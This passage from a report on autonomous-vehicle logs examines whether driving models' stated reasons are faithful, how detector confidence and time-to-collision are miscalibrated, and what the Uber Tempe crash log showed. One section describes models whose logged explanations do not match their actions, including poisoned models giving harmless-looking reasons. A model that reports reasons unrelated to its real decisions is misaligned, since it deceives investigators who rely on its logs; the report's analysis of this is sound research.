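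Other tests of Alpamayo-1.5 disagree. *VLADriveBench* (Yu and colleagues) edited the text in a simulator and found that it affects the model's actions, whereas ORION's text does not affect its actions. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the text with reasons for conflicting behaviours, and Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change. That test used a single scene, so the larger tests should count for more. The text probably has some influence on Alpamayo-1.5, but much less than the cameras do.

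An investigator could ask the model afterwards whether it would have braked without the pedestrian, but a model that gives a good answer may still have planned its path for other reasons. Chembu and colleagues put 7,285 questions about causes to 13 models. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, though its score may be low partly because unreadable answers counted as wrong. Across the models, the share of correct answers had almost no correlation (−0.1) with the accuracy of the planned paths.

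### Removing what the text names

In the other test, Manalu and colleagues changed the scene rather than the stated reason. They erased the object that a model had named as its reason, along with the object's shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. They did this for 157 objects with Alpamayo-1.5, 164 with Alpamayo-R1 and 104 with AutoVLA.

The new text never treated the erased object as still present, which is good evidence that the objects these models name depend on what is in the images. However, the path did not always match the manoeuvre in the new text. In one case, the text from Alpamayo-1.5 changed from a nudge to the right to a nudge to the left, but the path stayed about the same. The paper gives examples of such failures but not how often they occurred.

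In a related study of Alpamayo-R1, Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed the sensor inputs instead. According to Yu and colleagues, the path deviated 5.3 times as much when the text changed as when it didn't. A change in the text is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show that the text changed the path, because a serious disturbance could have changed both.

### Does the vehicle do what the text announces?

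A log reader will usually have only the original sentence and the original path. For both Alpamayo models, the path ended on the side named in the sentence in about half of the cases, no better than chance. I suspect this somewhat understates how often the two agreed. Manalu and colleagues judged the side by where the path ended, so a vehicle that nudged left within its lane on a road bending right would be counted as going right.

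Yu and colleagues took the road into account in their study of 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo-1.5. They first checked the text by hand without looking at the path. A third of the texts were unreliable, mostly because they described something that the images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. They found 61 of the 75 texts about keeping to the lane reliable, but only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes and three of the eight about yielding. Yielding is the category closest to the worked record, but eight texts are too few to establish a rate.

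Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 did not match the path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. One person did most of the labelling, and the sample deliberately covered many kinds of scene, so these rates may not hold in everyday driving. Still, the link between mismatches and unsafe paths is a good practical reason to log the text. A monitor could compare the text with the path while the vehicle is driving and flag mismatches, although the versions that Yu and colleagues built also raised many false alarms.

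### Consistency training

Developers can reply that better training can fix such mismatches. NVIDIA's consistency reward is one remedy, and Yu and colleagues describe a newer system, WorkDrive, whose training rewards agreement between the stated steering decision and the path.

Some evidence from the editing tests supports the developers. According to Manalu and colleagues, the Alpamayo-R1 they tested was trained only by imitation, while Alpamayo-1.5 has the same architecture but was also trained with reinforcement learning. When they swapped in a decision from another scene, Alpamayo-R1's path moved by 0.07 m and Alpamayo-1.5's by 0.48 m. The extra training may have made the path depend more on the content of the text, but it did not improve the match between the stated and actual direction.

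Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, argue that rewarding a match between decision and path is too weak. They compared Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. The path often improved even where the text stayed the same or got worse. One team member works at NVIDIA Research, so the criticism comes partly from the models' developer.

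They trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check more of the reasoning, from scene to path: whether the description fits the scene, whether the justification follows from the description, whether the decision follows from the justification, and whether the path fits both the decision and the justification. Rewarding a driving model for passing these checks improved its score on their measure of faithfulness by 4% over existing consistency training, and by 18% over training on path error alone. The model also responded 1.6 times as strongly as an existing one to rare situations that they had edited into images.

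Foutter and colleagues themselves prove that even perfect consistency would not establish faithfulness. A model whose path depends on the scene only through the text must pass all the checks, but passing them does not show that the path depends on the text. For example, one model could plan its path from the sentence "Stop for the pedestrian", while another plans from the images and separately writes the same sentence. Both would pass every check, and only editing the sentence would tell them apart. AutoVLA is close to the second case. Its path usually ended on the stated side, but rewriting the decision had only a tenth of the effect of blanking the cameras.

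Consistency training could even make a log less useful. Suppose a model brakes for shadows and writes "Keep lane, the road is clear". An investigator can tell from the mismatch that something is wrong. If training then teaches the model to write "Slow down for the vehicle ahead" whenever it brakes, it will still brake for shadows, but the log will no longer show the mismatch.

Language models that do not drive have a similar weakness. Researchers test for it by changing a cue in the input and checking whether the model's explanation reflects the change, as Chen and colleagues did in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Foutter and colleagues cite recent analyses that found unfaithful reasoning in natural settings too. Yu and colleagues cite work in which deliberately poisoned models acted on a hidden trigger while writing harmless-looking reasons. However, an omission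 alone does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful, because one sentence about a braking decision cannot list everything that affected it.

### What passengers hear

A developer might also have the car read its reasons aloud to reassure passengers. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, tested this with 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator. Each person took three automated rides of about four minutes, in varying order. On one ride the announcements were vague, using "vehicle" for anything from a bicycle to a car. On the other two they were specific but included errors, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist. One of these rides had an error in 1 of its 22 announcements, and the other in 12 of 24. The errors never affected the driving, which was safe and legal throughout.

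After each ride, participants answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Announcements | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Felt like taking over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

People were significantly more anxious on the ride with many errors than on either of the other rides. They also felt less safe on it than on the ride with specific announcements that were nearly all correct. The paper's abstract suggests that vague announcements also made people feel less safe, but the 0.04-point difference between the vague ride and the nearly all correct one was not significant. One participant wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching the road to make sure the vehicle was making the right decisions.

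The sample was small and nobody was in real danger, but the result suggests that a company whose system often confuses pedestrians with cyclists has an incentive to have it say "road user", because the vaguer term can keep passengers calmer. If the log stores the same wording, investigators can't see the error either. The vehicle should therefore log the specific text, whatever it tells the passengers.

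An explanation can also help people without being faithful. *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (Molaei, Robert and Banovic, 2025) found, in an experiment with 83 people, that written explanations with answers to follow-up questions improved people's understanding of an automated vehicle's decisions more than watching videos alone did. The researchers told participants that the videos came from an autonomous vehicle, but in at least an earlier part of the project, the videos came from a study of human drivers and a researcher typed the answers. An explanation that makes sense to a passenger or a jury may therefore describe reasoning that never took place.

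### The sentence in the worked record

An investigator could check most of the sentence that the model might log for the standing pedestrian, provided that the vehicle also stored its sensor data:

| Part of the sentence | How to check it |
| --- | --- |
| "Stop" | Compare it with the planned path, the braking request and the speed trace |
| "pedestrian" | Look at the camera images |
| "standing" | Compare the pedestrian's position in successive lidar scans |
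| "in our lane" | Compare that position with the lane markings |
| "36 m ahead" | Measure the distance in the lidar data |
| "for" | Rerun the model without the pedestrian, then with the sentence edited |

The first five checks establish whether the sentence accurately describes the street and the vehicle's behaviour. Only the word "for" gives a reason, and no stored value can confirm that reason. The sentence also omits how certain the model was and how close it came to driving on.

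For the last check, the vehicle has to store the exact text and everything else a replay needs, including the random seed. Without the seed, a replay might produce "Slow down for the parked car" before anyone had changed anything.

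## Whether confidence and time-to-collision values can be trusted

Even if the lidar detector in the worked record is calibrated, "Confidence, lidar: 0.91" could mean a 91% chance that a pedestrian was there, or a 91% chance that the object was a pedestrian if there was an object. Some fusion networks, such as the one in *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025), instead use "confidence" for weights on each sensor's internal data. A manufacturer could truthfully log such a weight in the same field. An outsider has to know what the number measures and how often it is wrong before using it as an explanation.

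### Calibration error

To test calibration, developers run a detector on scenes in which people have labelled the real objects. They sort the detections into bins by score, then compare each bin's average score with the share of its detections that were correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), an average of the gaps weighted by the number of detections in each bin:

ECE = Σ (detections in bin ÷ all detections) × |share correct − average score|

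An invented test of the lidar detector in the worked record, with 1,000 detections, might give these results:

| Score range | Detections | Average score | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 400 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 300 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.048 |

Although the ECE is only 0.08, just 75% of the detections in the top bin are correct, and these do the most to trigger braking. Because the ECE is an average over all detections, it can be even lower if the detector also outputs many weak detections, which tend to cluster near zero, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out. Adding 9,000 detections scored 0.03, of which 3% were correct, would reduce the ECE to 0.008 without improving the top bin.

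Other ways of averaging avoid some of this. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) reports one calibration error calculated from bins with equal numbers of predictions and another that treats each class separately. The error for pedestrians matters most for a braking decision, and a detector that is well calibrated on thousands of cars may be badly calibrated on people.

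### Why detectors are harder to calibrate than classifiers

An image classifier gives one answer per image, which is either right or wrong. A detector must also locate the object, so the tester has to decide how large a position error still counts as correct. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, counted a detection as correct if the class was right and the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was more than half of the area the two covered together. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, used the distance between the predicted and true centres, with a limit of 2 m.

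A two-metre error in the pedestrian's position is enough to change the decision in the worked record. A detection that puts the pedestrian at 36 m would still pass this test if the pedestrian were really at 38 m, where the TTC is 2.53 s and the vehicle should not brake yet.

Beemelmanns and colleagues therefore also calculated a calibration error that takes position into account, counting a detection 1 m off as only half correct. Including position raised the error from 8.6% to 27.2% for their camera detector, but only from 15.5% to 17.4% for their lidar detector. A camera detector's confidence score can thus indicate fairly well whether an object is present while being a poor guide to whether its logged position is accurate.

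Missed objects have no confidence score. Suppose a car passes 100 pedestrians and its detector outputs 50 detections, each scored 0.90, of which 45 are real people. The detector is perfectly calibrated, since 90% of its detections are correct, but it has missed 55 of the 100 pedestrians.

Filtering makes this harder to notice, because nobody can check the scores of detections the vehicle discarded before logging. The calibration error of the remaining detections also depends on the cutoff. Beemelmanns and colleagues averaged their results over 12 cutoffs from 0.05 to 0.60, but an investigator needs the error at the cutoff the vehicle used. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), Kuzucu and colleagues found that common test methods measure calibration and accuracy on different sets of detections, and they instead measured both on the detections a deployed system would keep.

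### Rain, darkness and an unfamiliar city

Mahin and colleagues trained five camera detectors on clear daytime scenes only, then tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. These are the calibration errors (ECE) for three of them:

| Detector | Clear | Rain | Night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO11m | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| DETR | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

A DETR score from a night drive would be nearly useless as a probability. ECE covers only the detections a model makes, so YOLO11m looks trustworthy in every condition even though it missed more pedestrians at night. The share of labelled pedestrians it found fell from 55% in clear daylight to 36% at night, while the share of its pedestrian detections that were correct barely changed, from 75% to 74%. The night scenes came from a different data set, which may explain part of the drop in pedestrians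 found.

Beemelmanns and colleagues tested one camera detector and one lidar detector on ordinary recordings and on the same recordings with simulated faults, such as snow, fog and missing lidar points. They also tried correcting the detectors' confidence scores with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from raw scores to observed frequencies. They fitted a separate curve for each class.

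| Test data and scores | Camera | Lidar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, raw scores | 8.6% | 15.5% |
| Simulated faults, raw scores | 13.0% | 22.5% |
| Ordinary, corrected scores | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Simulated faults, corrected scores | 7.4% | 7.1% |

The correction helped in both cases, but for lidar the remaining error was almost four times as large once conditions changed. A manufacturer that quoted 1.9% to an investigator after a crash in snow would be giving the error measured under the original conditions.

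In another test, they trained the camera detector and corrected its scores on scenes from Boston, then ran it in Singapore. The correction reduced the error from 10.1% to 5.1%. Both research teams tested only classes that the detectors were trained on, so the results do not cover other kinds of objects.

Calibration figures for separate sensors also do not show how a fused score behaves. Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026) explain in *SARFusion* that many fusion detectors tie the sensors together so closely that bad data from one can interfere with good data from the other. Fusion can also fail when both sensors work properly but their alignment drifts. *UP-Fuse* (2026) shows a fusion system merging two trucks into one object for this reason. If it merged two pedestrians, the log would contain one person with one score, and the separate sensors' calibration figures would not reveal the mistake.

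### Noisy data and missing experience

A detector can be uncertain because the data are noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because it had too few similar training examples (epistemic uncertainty). In heavy rain, only a handful of laser pulses may return from a pedestrian 36 m away, and more training would not add any. On a clear day, plenty of pulses return from a pedestrian carrying a large sheet of plywood, but the training data may not have included anyone like that.

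A single score mainly reflects noise in the data. If the detector has often seen such sparse returns, it may have learned that they come from a person about 60% of the time, so a score near 0.6 is reasonable. For the person with the plywood, training never tied the score to any frequency, so it could be 0.05 or 0.99. A reader who sees 0.62 in a log can't tell which kind of uncertainty lowered it.

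A second number, the object's familiarity to the network, could help investigators judge the confidence score. Beemelmanns and colleagues measured familiarity by comparing the network's internal values for an object with its values for correctly detected objects in training, and used the result to adjust the score. In Singapore, the adjustment reduced the camera detector's error from 5.1% to 3.6%. With the simulated faults, the error fell only from 7.4% to 7.2%. The calculation took about 9 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, and a simpler version with nearly the same accuracy took 0.6 milliseconds. Storing the familiarity next to the 0.91 would take a few bytes, and a low value would give an investigator reason not to rely on the score.

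### Temperature scaling, ensembles and conformal prediction

Temperature scaling corrects scores with a single number, T, which developers fit on labelled data after training. The software converts the score to log-odds, divides by T and converts the result back. To turn 0.91 into the observed 0.75, T has to be about 2.1:

ln(0.91 ÷ 0.09) ÷ 2.1 = 2.31 ÷ 2.1 = 1.10, which converts back to 0.75

The same T would raise a score of 0.35 to 0.43, although only 30% of detections with that score were correct in the invented test. Dividing by T pulls every score towards 0.5, so it cannot correct a detector whose scores are too high at both ends of the scale. Temperature scaling also transfers poorly to new conditions. With a separate T for each class, Beemelmanns and colleagues still measured errors of 10.3% for the camera and 13.4% for the lidar under simulated faults. A log of a system that uses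 temperature scaling should record the raw score, the corrected score and T.

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately for the same task, often from different random starting points. Disagreement among them is some indication that their training data lacked similar examples. An average score of 0.91 for an object is better supported when five networks all score it between 0.90 and 0.92 than when four give 0.99 and one gives 0.59. If the log stored all five scores, a reader could tell these cases apart.

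With detectors, however, the software first has to work out which boxes from the different networks belong to the same object. Beemelmanns and colleagues found that this step merged neighbouring objects in crowded scenes. Their ensemble of six networks was less accurate than a single network and slightly worse calibrated, with a calibration error of 9.1% against 8.6% for the camera. Running six networks also takes far more computing, so the ensemble seems a poor choice for a vehicle, at least with their way of grouping boxes.

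Conformal prediction adds a range with a stated success rate. Suppose a developer takes 99 detections with known true distances, sorts the distance errors by size, and finds that the 90th smallest is 1.2 m. The log can then record the distance as 36 m ± 1.2 m. If new detections resemble the 99, ranges made this way contain the true distance at least 90% of the time on average. At a closing speed of exactly 15 m/s, this range gives a TTC of 2.32 to 2.48 s, entirely below the 2.5 s limit.

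The 90% is an average over all cases, so the ranges may fail more often for pedestrians at night. The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions differ from those of the 99 detections. Similarly, *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* notes that ordinary detection thresholds tuned on familiar data do not guarantee any particular miss rate after the weather changes.

### If 0.91 really means 0.75

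The invented test found that lidar detections scored around 0.91 were right only 75% of the time. Putting 0.75 into the log-odds calculation for the worked record gives

0.49 − 0.62 + ln(0.75 ÷ 0.25) = 0.49 − 0.62 + 1.10 = 0.97

fused probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.97) ≈ 0.725

The vehicle braked because the raw score gave a result of 0.90. The corrected score gives a result well below the 0.85 that the vehicle's rule requires for braking, so under that rule it should have kept driving towards a person standing in its lane. The miscalibrated detector led to the right action here, but it would also make the vehicle brake whenever a false detection had the same three scores.

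Correcting only one sensor's scores can also mislead. Suppose a test of the radar showed that detections scored 0.35 were right 60% of the time. Applying this correction along with the lidar's raises the fused probability to about 0.88, and the vehicle brakes again. An investigator with calibration data for only the lidar would have attributed the wrong decision to the wrong sensor, so the comparison needs calibration data for all three sensors.

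### When sensors make the same mistake

Adding log-odds assumes that the sensors err independently. Take two detectors that each report a pedestrian in 80 of 100 scenes with a pedestrian and in 20 of 100 scenes without one. If their errors are independent, both report a pedestrian in 64 of the first hundred and 4 of the second. When both report one, the probability that a pedestrian is there is

64 ÷ (64 + 4) ≈ 0.94

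Now suppose that the same things, such as life-size advertising figures at bus stops, fool both detectors. They still raise 20 false alarms each, but 15 of these coincide:

64 ÷ (64 + 15) ≈ 0.81

Each detector alone is as reliable as before, so a calibration test of either would show no change. But software that treats the detectors as independent computes 0.94 and brakes, even though the true figure, 0.81, is below the threshold.

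If the camera in the worked record only repeats evidence from the lidar, its contribution should be zero. The fused probability is then 0.845, and the vehicle should not brake.

Repetition over time has the same effect. If a litter bin scores 0.6 ten times in a row, a tracker that treats every update as new evidence would multiply the odds of 1.5 together ten times and reach a probability of 0.98 within a second, even though nothing about the bin has changed.

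One remedy is to calibrate the fused value that the planner uses, by checking how often a value of 0.90 is right. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) does this with a probability that software builds up over time, though it covers lane-change prediction rather than braking. One of its methods, Venn–ABERS, gives an interval instead of a single value. A log entry of "0.80 to 0.92" would show that the 0.85 threshold lay inside the interval.

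### How far off a TTC can be

A TTC looks more solid than a confidence score because it has a unit and a formula. But the distance and speed in the formula are estimates. If the distance of 36 m may be wrong by 1 m and the closing speed of 15 m/s by 1 m/s, the extremes are

shortest TTC = 35 ÷ 16 ≈ 2.2 s

longest TTC = 37 ÷ 14 ≈ 2.6 s

The threshold of 2.5 s lies between them. Most of the spread comes from the speed error, since the distance error alone moves the TTC by less than 0.07 s either way. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 m and 1 m/s, the probability that the true TTC was below 2.5 s is roughly 72%. The worked record, however, has only "yes" in that row.

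Errors in time-to-collision (TTC) grow when the closing speed is low. A vehicle 5 m behind another and closing at 2 m/s has a TTC of 2.5 s. If the measured closing speed is off by up to 1 m/s, the true TTC could be anywhere from 1.7 to 5 s.

The TTC also depends on the point from which the vehicle measures distance. If it measures the 36 m from a roof lidar 2 m behind the front bumper, the pedestrian is only 34 m from the bumper and the real TTC is 2.27 s. A log should therefore specify where its distances are measured from, as well as define its scores.

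Investigators can reduce such errors afterwards, but the result will differ from the value the vehicle used. In their study of city buses, Gong and Wang smoothed the recorded distances and speeds using measurements from before and after each moment. This is sensible for judging how dangerous a situation was, but the later measurements were not available at the time of the braking decision. Even with smoothing, only 57 of the 123 braking events they classified had a valid TTC.

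They also calculated an enhanced TTC, which includes relative acceleration. This helps when a car ahead is braking, but *Acceleration Based Collision Criticality Metric for Holistic Online Safety Assessment* describes a flaw. If the car ahead stops before the collision, the formula treats it as reversing from that point.

For example, a vehicle travels at a steady 10 m/s, and a car 20 m ahead, moving at 5 m/s, starts braking at 5 m/s². The simple formula gives 4 s and the enhanced one gives 2 s. The car actually stops after 1 s, having travelled 2.5 m, so the vehicle reaches it after 22.5 m, or 2.25 s.

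### Pedestrians from the side

Calculating time to collision as distance divided by closing speed works for a person standing in the lane, but it works badly for someone approaching from the side because it ignores sideways movement. According to Criticality Metrics' *Time To Collision (TTC)*, the measure is much less valid in most situations at intersections. The definition in CCAM Taxonomy's *Time to collision (TTC)* (2024) accounts for both parties' paths and treats crossing situations separately from those along a lane.

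Suppose the pedestrian in the worked record is still 36 m ahead but 6 m to the right of the vehicle's centre line, running towards it at 2.5 m/s. The vehicle and the pedestrian would reach the same point after 2.4 s. If the software computes a TTC only for people already in the vehicle's path, which is 2 m wide, it computes none for this pedestrian during the first 2 seconds. When the pedestrian enters the path, the vehicle is 6 m away and the TTC is 0.4 s. If the software instead computes a TTC for everyone ahead, it also gets 2.4 s for a person standing safely on the pavement at the same distance.

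The UN group working on the DSSAD ran into this problem when it considered TTC as a recording trigger. GlobalAutoRegs lists a "Scenario Analysis of 'Euclidean TTC'" from 30 September 2025, by the European Commission and the German engineering company fka. The listing gives no formula, but judging by the name, Euclidean TTC is probably the straight-line distance between two road users divided by the rate at which that distance shrinks, which would take sideways movement into account.

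With that reading, here are the results for three pedestrians who are all 36 m ahead and 6 m to the side:

| Pedestrian | Distance along the lane ÷ speed | Euclidean TTC | Closest approach if nothing changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standing on the pavement | 2.40 s | 2.47 s | 6.0 m |
| Walking towards the lane at 1.5 m/s | 2.40 s | 2.43 s | 2.4 m |
| Running towards the lane at 2.5 m/s | 2.40 s | 2.40 s | 0 m |

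The Euclidean TTC gives the correct time for the runner well before the runner enters the vehicle's path. But it barely distinguishes the runner from the person on the pavement, who is in no danger. As the vehicle approaches that person, the value drops to 0.8 s, then rises as the vehicle draws level. A trigger based on this value alone would therefore fire for people waiting at bus stops.

The last column separates the three cases. Eggert and Puphal (2023) extend TTC in this direction with the time to closest encounter, which is defined even when two road users would pass without touching. A reader could learn much more from a log that stored this time and the distance at that moment than from one that stored only TTC. The Commission may have seen a similar need, since on 2 December 2025 it proposed a "Euclidean and predicted TTC trigger".

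All of these measures depend on the pedestrian's sideways speed, which the software estimates from successive positions. Reducing the walking speed from 1.5 m/s to 0.8 m/s would increase the closest approach in the second row from 2.4 m to about 4 m. The estimate is especially unreliable just after the software first detects someone, or after it drops an object's earlier positions, as Uber's path prediction did when an object's label changed.

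### What a wrong value still explains

A logged value does not have to be accurate to explain a decision. The software in the worked record braked because the lidar detector's output was 0.91, and it would have done so even if such detections were right only half the time. An investigator who found only the corrected 0.75 in the log would calculate 0.725 and could not explain the braking. Similarly, the software compared 2.4 s with 2.5 s, whatever the true TTC was. This is a strong reason never to overwrite raw values with corrected ones.

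A rule can also work well with miscalibrated scores. The developer may have chosen 0.85 by trying many thresholds and counting the missed pedestrians and false braking at each, without treating the fused value as a probability. Correcting the lidar score and keeping the old threshold would then test a rule that no vehicle has used. The finding that the vehicle "should not have braked" holds only if the company intended 0.85 to mean an 85% chance of a pedestrian.

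Investigators, regulators and courts also ask whether the vehicle was justified in acting on a confidence score. To answer, they need to know how often lidar detections of pedestrians with a score of 0.91 were correct at that distance, in that weather and with that software version. The manufacturer could deposit a calibration table for each version, so the vehicle would not have to store this information. The version number in the log would identify the right table.

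The table must be based on enough cases. If 75 of 100 comparable detections were correct, the true rate is probably between 66% and 82%. The vehicle in the worked record needed a lidar score of about 0.87 to brake. If that threshold is read as a probability, an investigator could say with some confidence that the evidence fell short of it. If only 15 of 20 detections were correct, the range is 53% to 89%, which includes 87%, so the investigator could not tell. A company may have only 20 comparable detections for pedestrians at 36 m on a wet night.

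## What recorded data showed in investigated crashes and false braking

The investigation of the Tempe crash relied on class labels, predicted paths and the times at which they changed, which are simpler values than calibrated confidence scores. On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's test vehicle was driving itself at about 44 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat, when a woman pushing a bicycle walked across the road ahead, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle hit her at 39 mph, and she died.

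### The Tempe log

The final report on the crash, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists what the ADS recorded. This is the sequence from the first detection, with speeds converted to m/s:

| Time before impact | Speed | Class | Sensor | Predicted path | System response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 s | 19.8 m/s | Vehicle | Radar | None | None |
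| 5.2 s | 19.9 m/s | Other | Lidar | Static | None |
| 4.2 s | 20.0 m/s | Vehicle | Lidar | Static | None |
| 3.9 s | 20.0 m/s | Vehicle | Lidar | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 20.0 m/s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Lidar | Alternates between static and the next lane | None |
| 2.6 s | 19.9 m/s | Bicycle | Lidar | Static | None |
| 2.5 s | 19.9 m/s | Bicycle | Lidar | Along the next lane to the left | None |
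| 1.5 s | 19.6 m/s | Other | Lidar | Static, partly in the vehicle's path | Plans to steer around it to the right |
| 1.2 s | 19.3 m/s | Bicycle | Lidar | In the vehicle's own lane | Detects an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 s | 18.1 m/s | Bicycle | Lidar | In the vehicle's own lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 17.4 m/s | | | | Operator takes the wheel and the ADS disengages |

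The label changes impaired the software's path prediction because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the label changed. At 5.2 s before impact, the software used lidar data to label a woman walking across the road "other" and treated her as a static object outside the car's path. At 4.2 s, it relabeled her "vehicle" but had no earlier positions to use, so it still predicted that she would not move.

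By 3.9 s, the label had lasted long enough for the software to use some earlier positions. It combined them with its assumption that vehicles follow their lane and predicted that she would travel along the next lane, parallel to the test vehicle. Over the following second, the label alternated several times between "vehicle" and "other", and each change erased the history. The change to "bicycle" erased it too, and the software predicted no movement at 2.6 s, then movement along the next lane at 2.5 s.

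At 1.5 s, the pedestrian was partly in the vehicle's lane, and the software treated her as a static object and planned to pass to her right. But she was walking from left to right, into the vehicle's planned path, and within 0.3 seconds the plan no longer worked. The software then detected the emergency, but it still misclassified her and predicted that she would ride along the lane.

### How much braking was still possible

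The logged speeds are enough to estimate how hard the vehicle would have had to brake at each point. The final report puts it about 74 m from the impact location at 3.9 s. Adding up the distance travelled between the later entries gives the other distances, and from them the required decelerations:

| Time before impact | Distance to the impact point | Required deceleration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.9 s | 74 m | 2.7 m/s² |
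| 2.5 s | 48 m | 4.2 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 28 m | 6.8 m/s² |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | 8.4 m/s² |

These figures ignore any delay in the brakes. Even so, a correct prediction 2.5 s before impact would have left time for firm but ordinary braking. At 1.2 s, the required deceleration exceeded Uber's limit of 7 m/s², which is consistent with NTSB's statement that preventing the collision was by then beyond the system's design specifications.

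Removing only the one-second suppression of braking, the best-known part of this design, would probably have changed little. The software could no longer avoid the collision within its limits, so without the timer it would just have sounded its alert and planned its gradual slowdown 1.2 s before impact instead of 0.2 s. The operator would have had an extra second of warning, but the vehicle still would not have braked hard.

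If the software had braked as hard as it was allowed to from 1.2 s before impact, to soften the collision, a rough calculation suggests the vehicle would have hit her at about 13.6 m/s instead of 17.4 m/s. Uber limited changes in deceleration to 5 m/s³, so building up to 7 m/s² from the slight slowing already under way would have taken more than a second. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the same calculation gives an impact speed of about 9.7 m/s. The limit therefore mattered about as much as the lost second, and an investigator could not have learned of it from the logged labels and paths.

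The vehicle slowed from 20.0 to 18.1 m/s before impact. The ADS had planned this slowdown 3.6 s before impact because its route turned right at the next intersection. Someone with only the speeds would easily have mistaken it for weak braking in response to the pedestrian.

### What investigators had to get elsewhere

The log contained the times, labels, predicted paths and planned actions, and Uber supplied the rules that connect them. Without those rules, a reader could see that the predicted path reset after each new label but would have to guess why. The reader could also see a second without hard braking, but not the timer that caused it. Only Uber could explain why it had added the timer.

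The group responsible for the automation report consisted of an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving unit and a senior technical adviser from Volvo, so the investigator had direct access to people who knew the systems.

Investigators could check the log's motion data against Volvo's control modules, which had recorded the vehicle's motion for 8 to 15 seconds around the crash. The two records agreed. The published account lists no second source for the labels or predicted paths. The module that normally recorded Volvo's AEB held no data because Uber's system had switched that function off.

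One of Volvo's records was also misleading. The car tightened the driver's seat belt 1.7 s after impact because its software had detected a possible departure from the road. NTSB concluded from the timing that the trigger was actually the vehicle's second contact with the pedestrian.

The data were useful for checking the operator's account. She told investigators she had been interacting with the ADS's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's records showed no alerts and no input from her at that time, and the inward-facing camera showed her looking down from about 6 s to 1 s before impact. Phone and streaming records showed she had been streaming a video throughout the trip.

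The investigators named her failure to monitor the road and the ADS as the probable cause. The contributing factors they listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators. They could not have established these failings from recorded decision factors. They needed interviews, company policies, training records, and the knowledge that Uber's fleet had already driven the route about 50,000 times. Other operators said they had occasionally met people crossing mid-block, so Uber could have anticipated the situation.

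The label remains poorly explained. One passage of the final report attributes the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to the absence of a crosswalk. Another states that the software could identify pedestrians outside crosswalks but did not expect them to cross there. If the second passage is right, the missing crosswalk explains why the software predicted the wrong path, but not why it mislabeled her. The bicycle she was pushing may have caused the misclassification, but the published table has no class probabilities or confidence scores to test this. The investigators described the dataset Uber gave them as comprehensive, and it may have included those values.

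Volvo's simulations suggest that its automatic emergency braking (AEB) might have prevented the crash. Across 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, the system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, which favours Volvo's system. However, in a British track test, the standard car also avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly.

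Uber ran its September 2018 software on the sensor data from the crash. It reported that the new version classified the pedestrian correctly at 88 m and began braking more than 4 s before the original time of impact. Because this version contained several changes, the result does not show which of them caused the improvement.

### The first reading of the same data

NTSB's *Preliminary Report* gave a shorter account of the system's behaviour, and some of it changed in the final version:

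| Point | Preliminary | Final |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First detection | About 6 s before impact | 5.6 s |
| Order of labels | Unknown object, vehicle, bicycle | Vehicle, other, then repeated changes |
| Emergency recognised | 1.3 s before impact | 1.2 s |
| Definition of emergency braking | Above 6.5 m/s² | Above 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³ |
| Emergency braking by the ADS | Not enabled | Held back for one second, then allowed if it would prevent the collision |
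| Alert to the operator | Not part of the design | Sounded 0.2 s before impact |
| Faults | None reported | None reported |

The differences in timing are small. The change in the description of emergency braking matters more, because the function was first described as switched off and later as subject to a delay and a condition. The log shows no hard braking, which fits either description. Investigators could choose between them only by learning more about the design, and both descriptions came from Uber.

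The preliminary report also repeated the operator's statement that neither of her phones was in use before the crash, but the streaming records later contradicted that statement.

Both reports found no faults, meaning that no sensor or computer reported a failure. The design itself was unsafe. Uber had designed the software to discard the pedestrian's history and hold back braking, so an investigator who looked only for error messages would have found none and cleared the system.

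### The Cruise robotaxi that moved off again

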